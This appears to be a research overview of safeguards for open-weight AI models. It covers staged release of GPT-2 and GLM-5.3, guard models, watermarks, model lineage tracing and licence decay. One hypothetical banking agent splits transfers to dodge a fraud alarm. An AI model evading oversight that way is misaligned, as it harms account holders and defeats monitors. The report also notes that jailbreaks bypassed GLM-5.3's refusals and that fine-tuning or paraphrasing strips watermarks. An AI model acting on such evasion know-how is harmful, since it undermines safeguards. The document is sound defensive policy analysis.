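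OpenAI watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but no evidence of direct misuse and little sign that they had the skill to carry it out. The discussion had died down by mid-May. This is fairly weak evidence of safety, as OpenAI acknowledges, because state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals don't usually plan in public.

A student at the Technical University of Munich reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish the result, but a group at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work because motivated actors could build the model themselves. This conclusion, the lack of observed misuse, and the benefits seen by then all contributed to the full release.

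*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, describes the delay as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also suggests a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. OpenAI picked its own partners, and an auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

Releasing a model's smaller versions before its larger ones works only if danger grows with size and developers can use the smaller versions to anticipate what the larger ones can do. That was plausible for GPT-2, but recent models can become more dangerous without getting bigger.

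### GLM-5.3, two weeks of restricted access

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is an example of this. Z.AI made it by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2 in the same comparison. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the training deliberately included practice at finding flaws, but that the model's ability to exploit them improved more than the designers had aimed for.

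Z.AI responded by staging the release according to who could use the model:

1. **Security partners:** On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced the model and gave selected partners access in controlled settings.
2. **Paying customers:** Subscribers to its coding service and users of its API came next. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the most sensitive exploit features remained restricted to vetted partners.
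3. **Everyone:** The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

While the main model's weights were still unavailable, Z.AI published those of a smaller relative, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash.

Under the stated plan, Z.AI would publish the full model only after testing it and strengthening its safety controls. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, say that the weights came out only once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. But Z.AI had already said at the announcement, before its partners had had much time to report anything, that full access would follow in two weeks. A fixed date makes a stage less useful as a test, because a worrying result has to be serious enough to justify breaking a public promise. Even so, a researcher at Concordia AI, the other organisation behind the framework, told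 Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI safeguarded the model with systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

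The refusals turned out to be weak. A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published tests in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The comparison is uneven, because Anthropic competes with Z.AI and a closed model can rely on protections that an open one can't. But the GLM-5.3 figures alone suggest that two weeks of hardening achieved little against even unskilled attackers.

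By then, copies were spreading. At one point, the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 listed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. Most quantised versions are made to fit a model on cheaper hardware, which gradually lowers the cost barrier that *Beyond Release* describes. That barrier was still considerable for GLM-5.3, since KIberblick put the minimum requirement at 217 GB.

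### Does staging help defenders or delay them?

Keeping weights from attackers also keeps them from defenders and researchers. Many interpretability researchers can't start work without the weights. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 during its security breach because the weights were already public. The guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help, Axios reports. Vetting may also favour large organisations that the developer knows, and Solaiman warns that leaving such decisions to developers concentrates power in their hands.

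Staged release can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models with similar abilities became widely available. Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

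Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the people who run the software have installed a fix. A head start therefore works for a given flaw only if:

time to find + time to fix + time to install < length of the head start

Suppose defenders need one week to find a flaw, the software's maintainers need two weeks to fix it, and most users take another four to install the update. Two weeks of restricted access would be too short for this seven-week process, but the nearly five months between Mythos Preview and the GLM-5.3 weights would be long enough.

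Most of the head start comes from the lag between closed and open models, which AISI estimated in July 2026 at four to seven months for hacking. Z.AI's delay added about a tenth to that. Delaying a model helps only if attackers can't already download one as good. GLM-5.3 met that condition, since it was much better at exploiting flaws than the other open models Z.AI tested.

Many defenders can benefit without the weights, so a hosted stage delays them little or not at all. Alongside the announcement, Z.AI launched a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Within days, engineers at Vercel, a web hosting company, had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs in websites, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Vercel's chief executive expected the model's low price to help defensive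 work.

The objection is stronger for defenders who can't send confidential code or evidence of a breach to an outside company, and for researchers who need to look inside the model. But a two-week wait wouldn't hurt them much either, especially since, as Solaiman notes, serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The GLM-5.3 delay was probably too short to do much good or harm.

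A longer stage would give defenders more time but hold back excluded researchers more. Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access only when the evidence supports it, but doing so quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. For hacking, this suggests tying the length of the delay to how fast people are installing fixes instead of setting a date in advance. For biology, where there is no patch to install, early access mainly gives testers more time to discover what the model can do.

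### Guard models

Developers can also publish a guard model, a separate model that filters inputs and outputs. If the guard model classifies a request as acceptable, the main model generates a reply, which the guard model checks before the user sees it. Whoever runs the system decides what to do with a flagged message, such as blocking it or passing it to a human reviewer.

Several large developers offer guard models with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama Guard sorts harmful content into categories, and Google offers the ShieldGemma family. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard checks a reply as the main model generates it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the company that uses it, so the company can change the rules without retraining the model.

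These tools mostly help people who want to use them. A small company building a homework assistant probably can't develop its own safety filter, but it can start from a published guard. Tse and colleagues add that guards help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors. Guards are particularly useful after harmless fine-tuning, because their weights are separate and don't change when a company retrains the main model.

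A guard filter can provide a large benefit, as Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, but an attacker can leave it out. Casper and colleagues therefore exclude such filters from their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models.

Guards require some extra computing and sometimes block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found with the guardrails on closed models. But a security team can adjust an open guard's rules or switch the guard off for its own investigators.

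### Split, locked and encrypted models

Three other methods would let people run a model on their own hardware without giving them a complete, readable copy. Casper and colleagues discuss them as possible steps towards an open release. A model shared by any of these methods isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because its users can't run all of it independently.

With **split deployment**, a developer could publish most of the network's layers and keep a few on its own server. The user's computer would run the first layers and send the intermediate results to the server, which would run the missing layers and send back its output so the user's computer could finish the calculation. The developer could watch for misuse and stop serving its layers if it found a serious problem.

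This makes a language model slow, because it has to finish each token before it starts the next, and each token needs a trip to the server. Z.AI's API produces about 90 tokens per second with GLM-5.3, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 11 seconds. If each trip added 50 milliseconds, the same reply would take just over a minute. Image generators that refine a picture in repeated steps have a similar problem.

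Users may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, because they can see what goes into them and what comes out, and could train replacements on enough of these pairs. In the small models that researchers have studied, attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion. Keeping more layers private should make this harder, but it also gives users less of the model to examine and modify. Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet understands how the effort such an attack takes changes with the size of the model or the share that is hidden. Until someone measures this, a developer can't know how many layers to keep private.

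**Hardware locking** ties a model to particular secure chips, which verify that the model has permission to run on them. Tse and colleagues describe a related approach in which the developer encrypts the weights and a graphics processor manages the keys, so that nobody can run or modify the model without authorised decryption. This could make vetted downloads much safer, because if a recipient passed the files on, other machines couldn't use them.

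Hardware locking requires specialised hardware, which smaller developers and many of their users may be unable to afford. Someone would also have to keep the system working as chips and software change. A lock on copying doesn't by itself prevent misuse by an approved user, whose prompts the developer may never see. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could help with safety only in niche applications.

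**Homomorphic encryption** makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. If f is the original model and F is its encrypted form, then for any input x:

decrypt( F( encrypt(x) ) ) = f(x)

A developer could publish F and keep for itself the ability to encrypt inputs. Users would run the model on their own machines but would have to send each prompt to the developer's API for encryption, where the developer could refuse it. They would presumably also need the developer to decrypt the answers, since a key that decrypts the output might also decrypt the weights.

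Calculating with encrypted numbers takes far more work than calculating with ordinary ones. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that existing systems can in practice handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2 would be too big, and Kimi K3 is about 56,000 times the size of a model with 50 million parameters. Most work on the technique aims to protect users' private data rather than to release models safely. Later in 2026, Tse and colleagues knew of no demonstration of cryptographic or hardware-based methods at frontier scale.

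## What can be traced or corrected after release?

After a release, researchers can sometimes identify the model that wrote a text, or the older model that a new one is based on. They can't yet prove how a developer trained a large model. Hosting platforms can take down harmful versions, and developers can publish safer ones. These measures give people information or help them attribute a harm, but they don't prevent misuse, because existing copies keep working.

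### Watermarks in text

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a model's output that a reader won't notice but that someone with a secret key can detect. One common method uses the key to divide the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and makes the model favour green tokens. Its two main settings, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), are γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary, and δ, the strength of the preference for green tokens. In the original version, the lists change with the preceding tokens, so the same token can be green in one sentence and red in the next.

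A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. This has little effect when the next word is almost certain, but it can change whether the model writes "big" or "large".

To check a text, someone with the key counts its green tokens. In a text without the watermark, the count follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) sets out, like the number of heads from a biased coin. For a reasonably long text, this is close to a normal distribution, so the checker can calculate how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would give:

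z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25. Without a watermark, it should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If it has 80, z is 4.9, and only about one in two million unwatermarked texts would score that high. If it has 60, z is 1.6, which about one in 20 unwatermarked texts would reach by chance.

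Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 40% of the tokens are green, z is only 2.4 for a 50-token text, compared with 4.9 for the 200-token one. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone rewrote half of the 200-token text in their own words, it would have about 65 green tokens, and z would fall to 2.4.

Even a strict detection threshold produces false accusations when people apply it to many texts. A university that checked 50,000 honest essays with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 500 of them.

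### Why the watermark has to be in the weights

The developer of a closed model can add the preference for green tokens while the model generates text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that this doesn't work for an open model, because users can skip that step. The developer has to change the model's weights so that the probabilities it produces already favor green tokens. The same is true of open image generators, because users can skip any step that adds a watermark to a finished picture.

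One way to do this is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's output. The developer trains the model to imitate a version of itself that follows the green-list rule, until the preference becomes part of its weights.

Another method, GaussMark, adds a small amount of random noise to some of the weights and uses the noise as the key. To test a text, the developer calculates the gradient, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely. If the text came from the watermarked model, the gradient should point slightly towards the noise:

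score = (ξ · g) ÷ (σ × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the noise, σ its standard deviation, g the gradient and ‖g‖ its length. For unrelated text, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so a checker can read it like the z-score above. The calculation requires both the key and a copy of the original model, so a teacher or journalist couldn't run it without the developer's help.

### Which changes erase a watermark

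Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive common changes to open models. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, then generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each modified version. The table shows the percentage of these texts that the detector recognised when the threshold allowed 5% false positives, so a score near 5% means that the watermark has gone.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
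|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (NF4 method) | 98% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights (WANDA method) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the original model | 50% | 68% |
| Merge weighted 70% towards the original | 17% | 33% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 75% | 69% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

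Casper and colleagues cite this study as evidence that quantisation and pruning can make watermarks undetectable, but nearly all the watermarks survived both. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest this is because both techniques are designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible.

Fine-tuning on web text damaged the watermark far more, even though it wasn't designed to remove it. A company could erase the watermark just by adapting the model to its own documents. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights, would do less damage. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on mathematics, the detector still recognised at least 95% of general texts from models with either watermark, though the signal weakened more in mathematical writing.

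The merging test was harsher than most real merges, because people usually merge models from the same family. If the developer published only a watermarked version, every model derived from it would start with the watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first text watermark designed specifically to survive merging, and tests it on several fine-tuned models and repeated merges.

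Training for longer on watermarked text also helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In an experiment on a model with GPT-2's architecture, Gloaguen and colleagues used about 9 billion tokens of distillation instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector recognised 91% of texts, compared with 66% for the standard version. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, the gain was smaller, from 73% to 84%. Doing this for a frontier model would be expensive.

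### The cost to quality

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but changes the model's writing more. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tries to improve this trade-off. It starts with faint GaussMark noise, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for texts that score well on the detection test. To protect quality, it keeps the model's writing close to good human text instead of the original model's output, because a stronger watermark has to move the model away from that output.

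The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on 200-token continuations of news stories, at a 1% false positive rate. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and lower is usually better.

| Method | Where the watermark is | Texts detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 1.0% | 6.55 |
| Distilled green list | Weights | 58.2% | 7.04 |
| GaussMark | Weights | 71.2% | 6.78 |
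| MarkTune | Weights | 98.2% | 6.75 |
| Green list, strong setting | Added during generation | 99.6% | 8.14 |
| SynthID, from Google | Added during generation | 99.4% | 6.73 |

MarkTune comes close to the best methods for closed models, with little loss of quality. Its improvement over GaussMark was mostly in detection, which rose from 62.2% to 93.0% on long answers to questions, but its perplexity was slightly worse.

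A determined user can still defeat the watermark. When Zhao and colleagues ran the news texts through a paraphrasing program on a mild setting, the detector recognised 83.6% of them. On a stronger setting, it recognised 27.0%, which was better than any rival but too low to rely on. The watermark remained fairly easy to detect after 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning damaged it much more in the earlier tests.

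Even a durable watermark identifies a model and not a person, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same one. During a staged release, a developer could trace a leak by giving each early recipient a copy watermarked with a different key. Zhao and colleagues found that text made with one key rarely triggered the detector for another. Separate keys no longer help after public release, and anyone who wants unmarked text can use an open model that never had a watermark.

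### Identifying a model and its ancestors

With access to the weights, a researcher can examine the model itself as well as its output. Developers can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, a mark that identifies the model. Casper and colleagues describe some fingerprints that are unusual behaviours, such as a particular response to a secret prompt, and others that are noise spread across the weights. Some fingerprints are hard to remove but remain vulnerable to distillation and to attacks that combine several kinds of modification.

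Researchers can also look for signs that models without fingerprints are related, which Casper and colleagues call heritage inference. The simplest task is to test whether two models came from separate training runs. One approach relies on the arbitrary order of units within a layer. Training starts from random numbers, so the twelfth units in two unrelated models should resemble each other only by chance. If one model descends from the other, units in the same positions should still match.

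The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units in one of them many times and measures again after each shuffle:

p = (1 + shuffles at least as similar as the original order) ÷ (1 + all shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles produces as close a match as the original order, p is 0.001. Unrelated models would give such a result about once in a thousand tests.

This shows that two models are related, but not which came first. To reconstruct a family tree, researchers can start from the distances between models' weights, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose model B is equally close to A and C, which are further from each other. B could be the parent of both, or the middle of a chain that starts with either A or C. To choose between these trees, researchers need a clue about which model came first, such as a statistic that tends to rise or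 fall as training continues. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone.

Current methods have trouble with several common cases:

- **Merged models** have more than one parent, while most methods assume a single line of descent. Researchers also lack a precise way to measure how much each parent contributed.
- **Distilled models** learn from another model's output, so their weights may look nothing like their teacher's. They may also have a different architecture.
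- **Disguised models** come from people who want to hide their origin. Someone could reorder a model's units without changing its output, which would defeat the simple test above unless the tester first worked out which units correspond.

Comparing models' outputs could help trace distillation, and a text watermark might too. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unwatermarked model to imitate a watermarked one of the same architecture, the imitator picked up most of the watermark's detectable signal.

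Scale is another obstacle. Xu, Ye and Zhou (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. Comparing every pair would take about 2.3 trillion tests. If people uploaded another thousand models in a day, comparing them with the existing collection would take 2.1 billion more tests. A single test takes little compute, but a platform would need to narrow the candidates first, for example by architecture. Casper and colleagues consider continuous monitoring of the whole ecosystem impractical with current methods.

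If testers find a fault in a popular model, even a partial family tree of models would show some of the derivatives that might share it. Tse and colleagues describe a proposal for a searchable atlas of public models that would help researchers find these derivatives.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

Heritage inference can't show that a developer kept its promises about training. If a company says that it filtered certain virology papers out of the data, outsiders can't confirm this by looking at the weights, and the company may be unwilling to publish the data. Proof of training is meant to let outsiders check such a claim without seeing the data. In outline, it would work like this:

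1. **Commit:** the developer publishes a short cryptographic code that fixes the training data, starting weights and procedure without revealing them.
2. **Prove:** the developer trains the model and produces a mathematical proof that this procedure, applied to this data, led to the published weights.
3. **Verify:** an outsider checks the proof. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the outsider learns nothing else about the data.

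The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proof requires, which Casper and colleagues consider prohibitive for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. If proving a calculation took 1,000 times as much work as doing it, for example, a proof for a $10 million training run would cost $10 billion. Someone would also have to build a system for issuing, storing and checking the certificates.

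Current research on proof of training mostly concerns simple properties, such as whether the training data included a particular document. A developer might be able to prove that it ran a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the proof would be equally valid if the filter missed half of the hazardous material. Many safety methods are also hard to define precisely enough for a mathematical proof. A proof applies only to the weights it describes, so a fine-tuned model would need a new one. Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to help with safety only in niche applications, even if researchers make it more efficient.

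### Removing harmful versions

Once a model is public, its developer's influence over it depends largely on other companies. Tse and colleagues regard hosting platforms and the companies that run models for others as the main remaining points of control.

Platforms host so many uploads that they struggle to reliably find the models that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues. By the time a platform acts, others may have copied the model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models with their refusals removed, found that other users repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats. One account, huihui-ai, had published 192 originals, which other users had turned into roughly 1,800 compressed versions, more than nine for each.

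These copies are in separate accounts and often on other sites. If Hugging Face removes the original, versions on Ollama remain available. A platform can recognise an exact copy by comparing the files, but compression by quantisation changes the file. Finding altered copies would require a fingerprint or heritage test that still works after quantisation.

Image generators spread in the same way. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models adapted for harmful services, describes a large-scale move to an archive called CivArchive after Civitai, a site for sharing such models, changed its policy. Models that platforms removed often remained available elsewhere. *Monet* recommends that platforms coordinate their moderation and that companies screen models before offering them through an API.

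Removing a model probably does more good if it happens early. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that people built more applications in response to compressed and mirrored versions than to new uploads on Hugging Face. A platform that removes a model before anyone has repackaged it could therefore keep it away from many casual users. Early removal would not stop someone who had already downloaded the model or who knew how to make another.

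### Replacing a faulty model

A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. A malicious user has a reason to keep the old one, particularly if the correction makes the model refuse more often.

Derivatives make a faulty model harder to replace. A company that has fine-tuned the model can't just install the new weights, because it would lose its own changes. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. Someone would also have to tell the company about the fault, and the developer may not know that the derivative exists. A family tree of models would help, as long as the company had published its derivative and provided contact details.

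### What monitoring and incident reports miss

Developers have to learn about a fault before they can correct it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with federal agencies and outside experts. They divide monitoring into six areas: whether a system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, how secure it is, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are.

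Their report's findings suggest that monitoring an open model would be especially difficult, although the report isn't specifically about open weights and doesn't cover the spread of models. Developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the company running it monitors that use and passes on what it learns. Privacy law or promises to customers can prevent the company from sharing its logs. When someone runs a model on their own computer, there may be no such company and no logs.

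Incident reporting could fill some of these gaps, but Rao and colleagues describe a disorganized system. Existing databases use different criteria, the term "AI incident" has no settled definition, and, according to the literature they review, no central body receives reports. Workshop participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so it is likely to miss harms that go unreported in the news.

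A person harmed by an application built on an open model may not know which model it uses, and even the company behind the application may know only the name of a derivative. A useful report of the harm would identify the base model and version. Otherwise, the base model's developer might never learn that the problem began there.

As CFG notes, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor for misuse. The code encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

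### How use restrictions disappear

Some developers use licences to forbid certain uses, such as surveillance. On Hugging Face, someone who publishes a derivative has to state the restrictions again, and many people don't. Xu and colleagues found that evidence of restrictions has a half-life of 1.31 derivation steps, where each step is one model made from another. This implies:

share remaining after n steps = 0.5^(n ÷ 1.31)

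About 59% of the evidence remains after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of descendants have too little public information for anyone to determine which restrictions apply. Xu and colleagues call this limit the "governance horizon".

More restrictions disappear when people build applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written for machine learning survive only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, survive from start to finish in 95.1% of cases.

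A missing label matters more to a company that wants to comply with the original developer's restrictions than to a criminal, who would ignore them anyway. Without the label, the company may not know that its intended use is prohibited. Heritage inference could help by identifying the parent model, whose licence the company could then check.

Many popular models have no licence terms restricting how they are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences. It argues that the most common of these, Apache 2.0, does not allow limits on downstream use. About 21% have custom licences or separate policies that restrict use.

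*Don't Trust the Label* recommends that anyone who needs others to obey a restriction should add contractual terms or limit who can download the model. Those measures would apply to people who get the weights from the developer, but would probably have little effect on someone who finds a re-uploaded copy without the terms.

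## How do researchers and safety institutes classify the safeguards?

Researchers mostly agree on which protective measures exist for open-weight models, but not on which ones count as safeguards. Some sort safeguards by the stage of a model's life when they act. Others sort them by location, function or the harm they address. A measure that is central to one scheme can be missing from another, as is the case with guard models.

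### Five stages and two tests

Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, divide the safeguards into five stages, which are data curation, training, evaluation, release and monitoring. They use these stages to organise 16 open research problems, four about evaluation and three about each of the others. Work on data curation and training is meant to make tampering harder, work on release and monitoring is meant to show how people use a model and what risks follow, and work on evaluation does some of both.

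A measure has to pass two tests to be included:

- It uses methods from machine-learning research.
- It applies to open-weight releases, and users can't trivially disable it.

The table shows where these tests draw the line at each stage.

| Stage | Included | Related measures left out |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Filtering out hazardous material | Filtering only to improve quality |
| Training | Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Ordinary refusal training |
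| Evaluation | Tests that modify the model | Tests that only send prompts |
| Release | Split, hardware-locked and encrypted models | Beta testing, monitoring of hosted fine-tuning |
| Monitoring | Model watermarks, heritage inference, proof of training | Tracing of AI-generated content, incident reports |

Casper and colleagues exclude eleven kinds of risk management. Five are technical: ordinary safety fine-tuning, content filters and similar add-ons, tests that rely on prompts alone, methods for tracing AI-generated content, and monitoring of hosted fine-tuning. The other six are policies or procedures: rules on acceptable use, documentation, identity checks on customers, incident reporting, watching for misuse, and withdrawing or replacing a faulty model.

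Casper and colleagues exclude guard models, which use machine learning, because anyone running the main model can leave them out. They exclude documentation and identity checks because these aren't machine-learning methods. They stress that they don't regard the excluded measures as unimportant. They were writing a research agenda, and publishing better documentation doesn't require a research breakthrough.

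The tests are less strict than they seem. Deleting a filter is trivial, but tamper-resistant fine-tuning counts as a safeguard even though AISI estimates that people can undo it in minutes. Hardware locking and homomorphic encryption are both listed under release, although the first depends on secure chips and the second on cryptography.

Casper and colleagues leave out beta testing because it raises no open technical problems specific to open weights. Their release stage therefore consists of methods that nobody has shown working at frontier scale, and omits the ordinary staging that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and Z.AI used for GLM-5.3. Leaving it out makes sense for a research agenda, but a developer who used the five stages as a checklist would miss the most practical option at release.

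### How earlier overviews compare

Casper and colleagues compare their five stages with four earlier overviews, and mark each stage as covered or not:

- *Open horizons* (2024), which Elizabeth Seger wrote for the British think tank Demos in partnership with Mozilla
- a scheme from Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups
- AISI's overview from August 2025
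- the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, which François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published as *A Different Approach to AI Safety*

They credit Seger, Partnership on AI and AISI with all five stages, but François and colleagues with only data curation and training.

Casper and colleagues also list the overviews that discuss each of the eleven measures they exclude. Counting those references shows differences that the marks do not.

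| Overview | Stages marked as covered, out of 5 | Excluded measures discussed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| *Open horizons* | 5 | 10 |
| Partnership on AI | 5 | 8 |
| AISI | 5 | 6 |
| François and colleagues | 2 | 4 |

By this count, Seger's *Open horizons* is the broadest. It draws on an expert workshop held in June 2024. OpenMined, which took part, says in a post also titled *Open Horizons* that the report emphasizes outside oversight and technical ways to make both open and closed models more transparent. Outside oversight isn't a technical safeguard under the two tests, so it isn't included in the count.

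AISI's five marks match its text, which has a passage on each stage. However, its passage on staged deployment describes releasing a model step by step and watching how people use it, and doesn't mention the split or encrypted models that Casper and colleagues include at that stage. The two works therefore recommend mostly different measures under the same heading.

The marks for François and colleagues are less consistent. Part of their paper lists tools in tables, and the closest entry to data curation is one line on CTRL, a framework for curating data to reduce jailbreaking. They otherwise left pretraining out of scope, except for removing child sexual abuse material from image datasets. The mark for training rests on similarly brief entries for TAR and circuit breaking.

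If a line or two is enough to earn a mark, the paper should arguably get one for monitoring as well. Its tables list a set of hashes (short codes that identify files) that can be used to identify models known to produce child sexual abuse imagery. They also list Stable Signature, which builds a watermark into an image generator's weights so that a picture can be linked to the model that made it. Casper and colleagues exclude ways to trace content and may have put such entries in that group, but they count watermarks built into the weights as a form of model provenance.

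The other two crosses seem fair. The evaluation tools in the tables are mostly benchmarks and automated attacks that work through prompts, and none is presented as a way to test a model after changing its weights. The framework also has no step for release.

### What a yes-or-no mark hides

A tick doesn't show how thoroughly an overview covers a subject. AISI gets the same tick for data curation, tamper-resistant training and staged deployment. In the same paper, Casper and colleagues use a finer scale to survey developers' documentation: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section. On that scale, AISI would get the top grade for data curation, which it discusses at length with results from its own research. It would get "a paragraph" for tamper-resistant training and "one to three sentences" for staged deployment.

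The marks don't show whether a method works, either. AISI's tick for tamper-resistant training refers to a passage explaining how easily people can undo that training. The entry for TAR in François and colleagues gives the method's purpose, but not its poor results when Qi and colleagues attacked it. François and colleagues acknowledge that listing tools is only a start. They cite research that found many tools in an international catalogue for trustworthy AI used faulty or discredited methods to measure qualities such as fairness.

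Listing safeguards in separate rows also makes it hard to see how they work together. Circuit breaking, for example, is weak on its own but useful alongside filtered data. AISI says measures can meaningfully reduce risk, especially in combination, but none of these schemes shows which combinations are worth the effort.

Some of the researchers who made the comparison were marking their own work. Seger and four AISI researchers co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, and Kevin Klyman of Stanford co-wrote both that paper and the one by François and colleagues. There's no sign of simple favouritism, since Klyman's earlier paper got the lowest score. A bigger problem is that Casper and colleagues based their stages partly on the four overviews they then marked. Full marks may therefore reflect where the categories came from more than how complete an overview is.

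### Sorting by harm

François and colleagues got low marks largely because their aim differed from that of most other work on open weights. Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 experts together in San Francisco in November 2024 to work out how people who build products with open models could make them safer. The experts concentrated on accidents and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, while most of the other work is more concerned with a capable attacker who modifies the model.

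Their scheme is a grid whose rows are five kinds of harm: child sexual abuse, other harmful content, discrimination, leaks of private information, and attacks on the model such as jailbreaks. The columns are steps in building a product: collecting data for tuning and testing, tuning the model, filtering, evaluation and monitoring. Each cell lists the tools available for that harm at that step.

This makes it easier to see gaps. The row for discrimination has several datasets and a few evaluation tools, but nothing under tuning, filtering or monitoring. For child safety, François and colleagues found no open benchmark and few tools for tuning a model. Most of the filters they found recognise abuse images by comparing them with databases of known material, so they miss newly generated ones. That is a serious weakness, given how many people use modified open image generators to make such material.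 It doesn't show up in a scheme with a single category for filtering.

The two approaches reflect a disagreement over what makes AI safe. François and colleagues argue that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model inside it. They give the example of a banking agent that can check balances, save payment templates and schedule payments. Each ability is harmless on its own, but the agent could combine them to send three transfers of $9,999 at night without triggering the alarm that a single transfer of $30,000 would have raised. Filtering the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs all three abilities for its job. A monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions might catch it.

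The argument is convincing when the bank wants the system to be safe, but it doesn't apply to someone who downloads the weights and builds a different system without the monitor. Only the safeguards the developer built into the model still matter then, so Casper and colleagues focus on those. Their scheme is the better guide to deliberate misuse by people who can modify a model, while the grid is more useful for accidents in products that use open models. François and colleagues believe that accidents, casual abuse and poorly judged deployments account for many of today's most pressing risks and get too little attention in debates about openness.

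### AISI's three groups

AISI sorts safeguards by whether they are part of the model, sit outside it, or consist of steps that a developer takes.

| Group | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Data curation, tamper-resistant fine-tuning, model provenance | Further training or other changes can weaken them |
| Scaffolding-based | Marks and metadata on AI-generated content, filters and other monitoring tools | Users can remove them easily |
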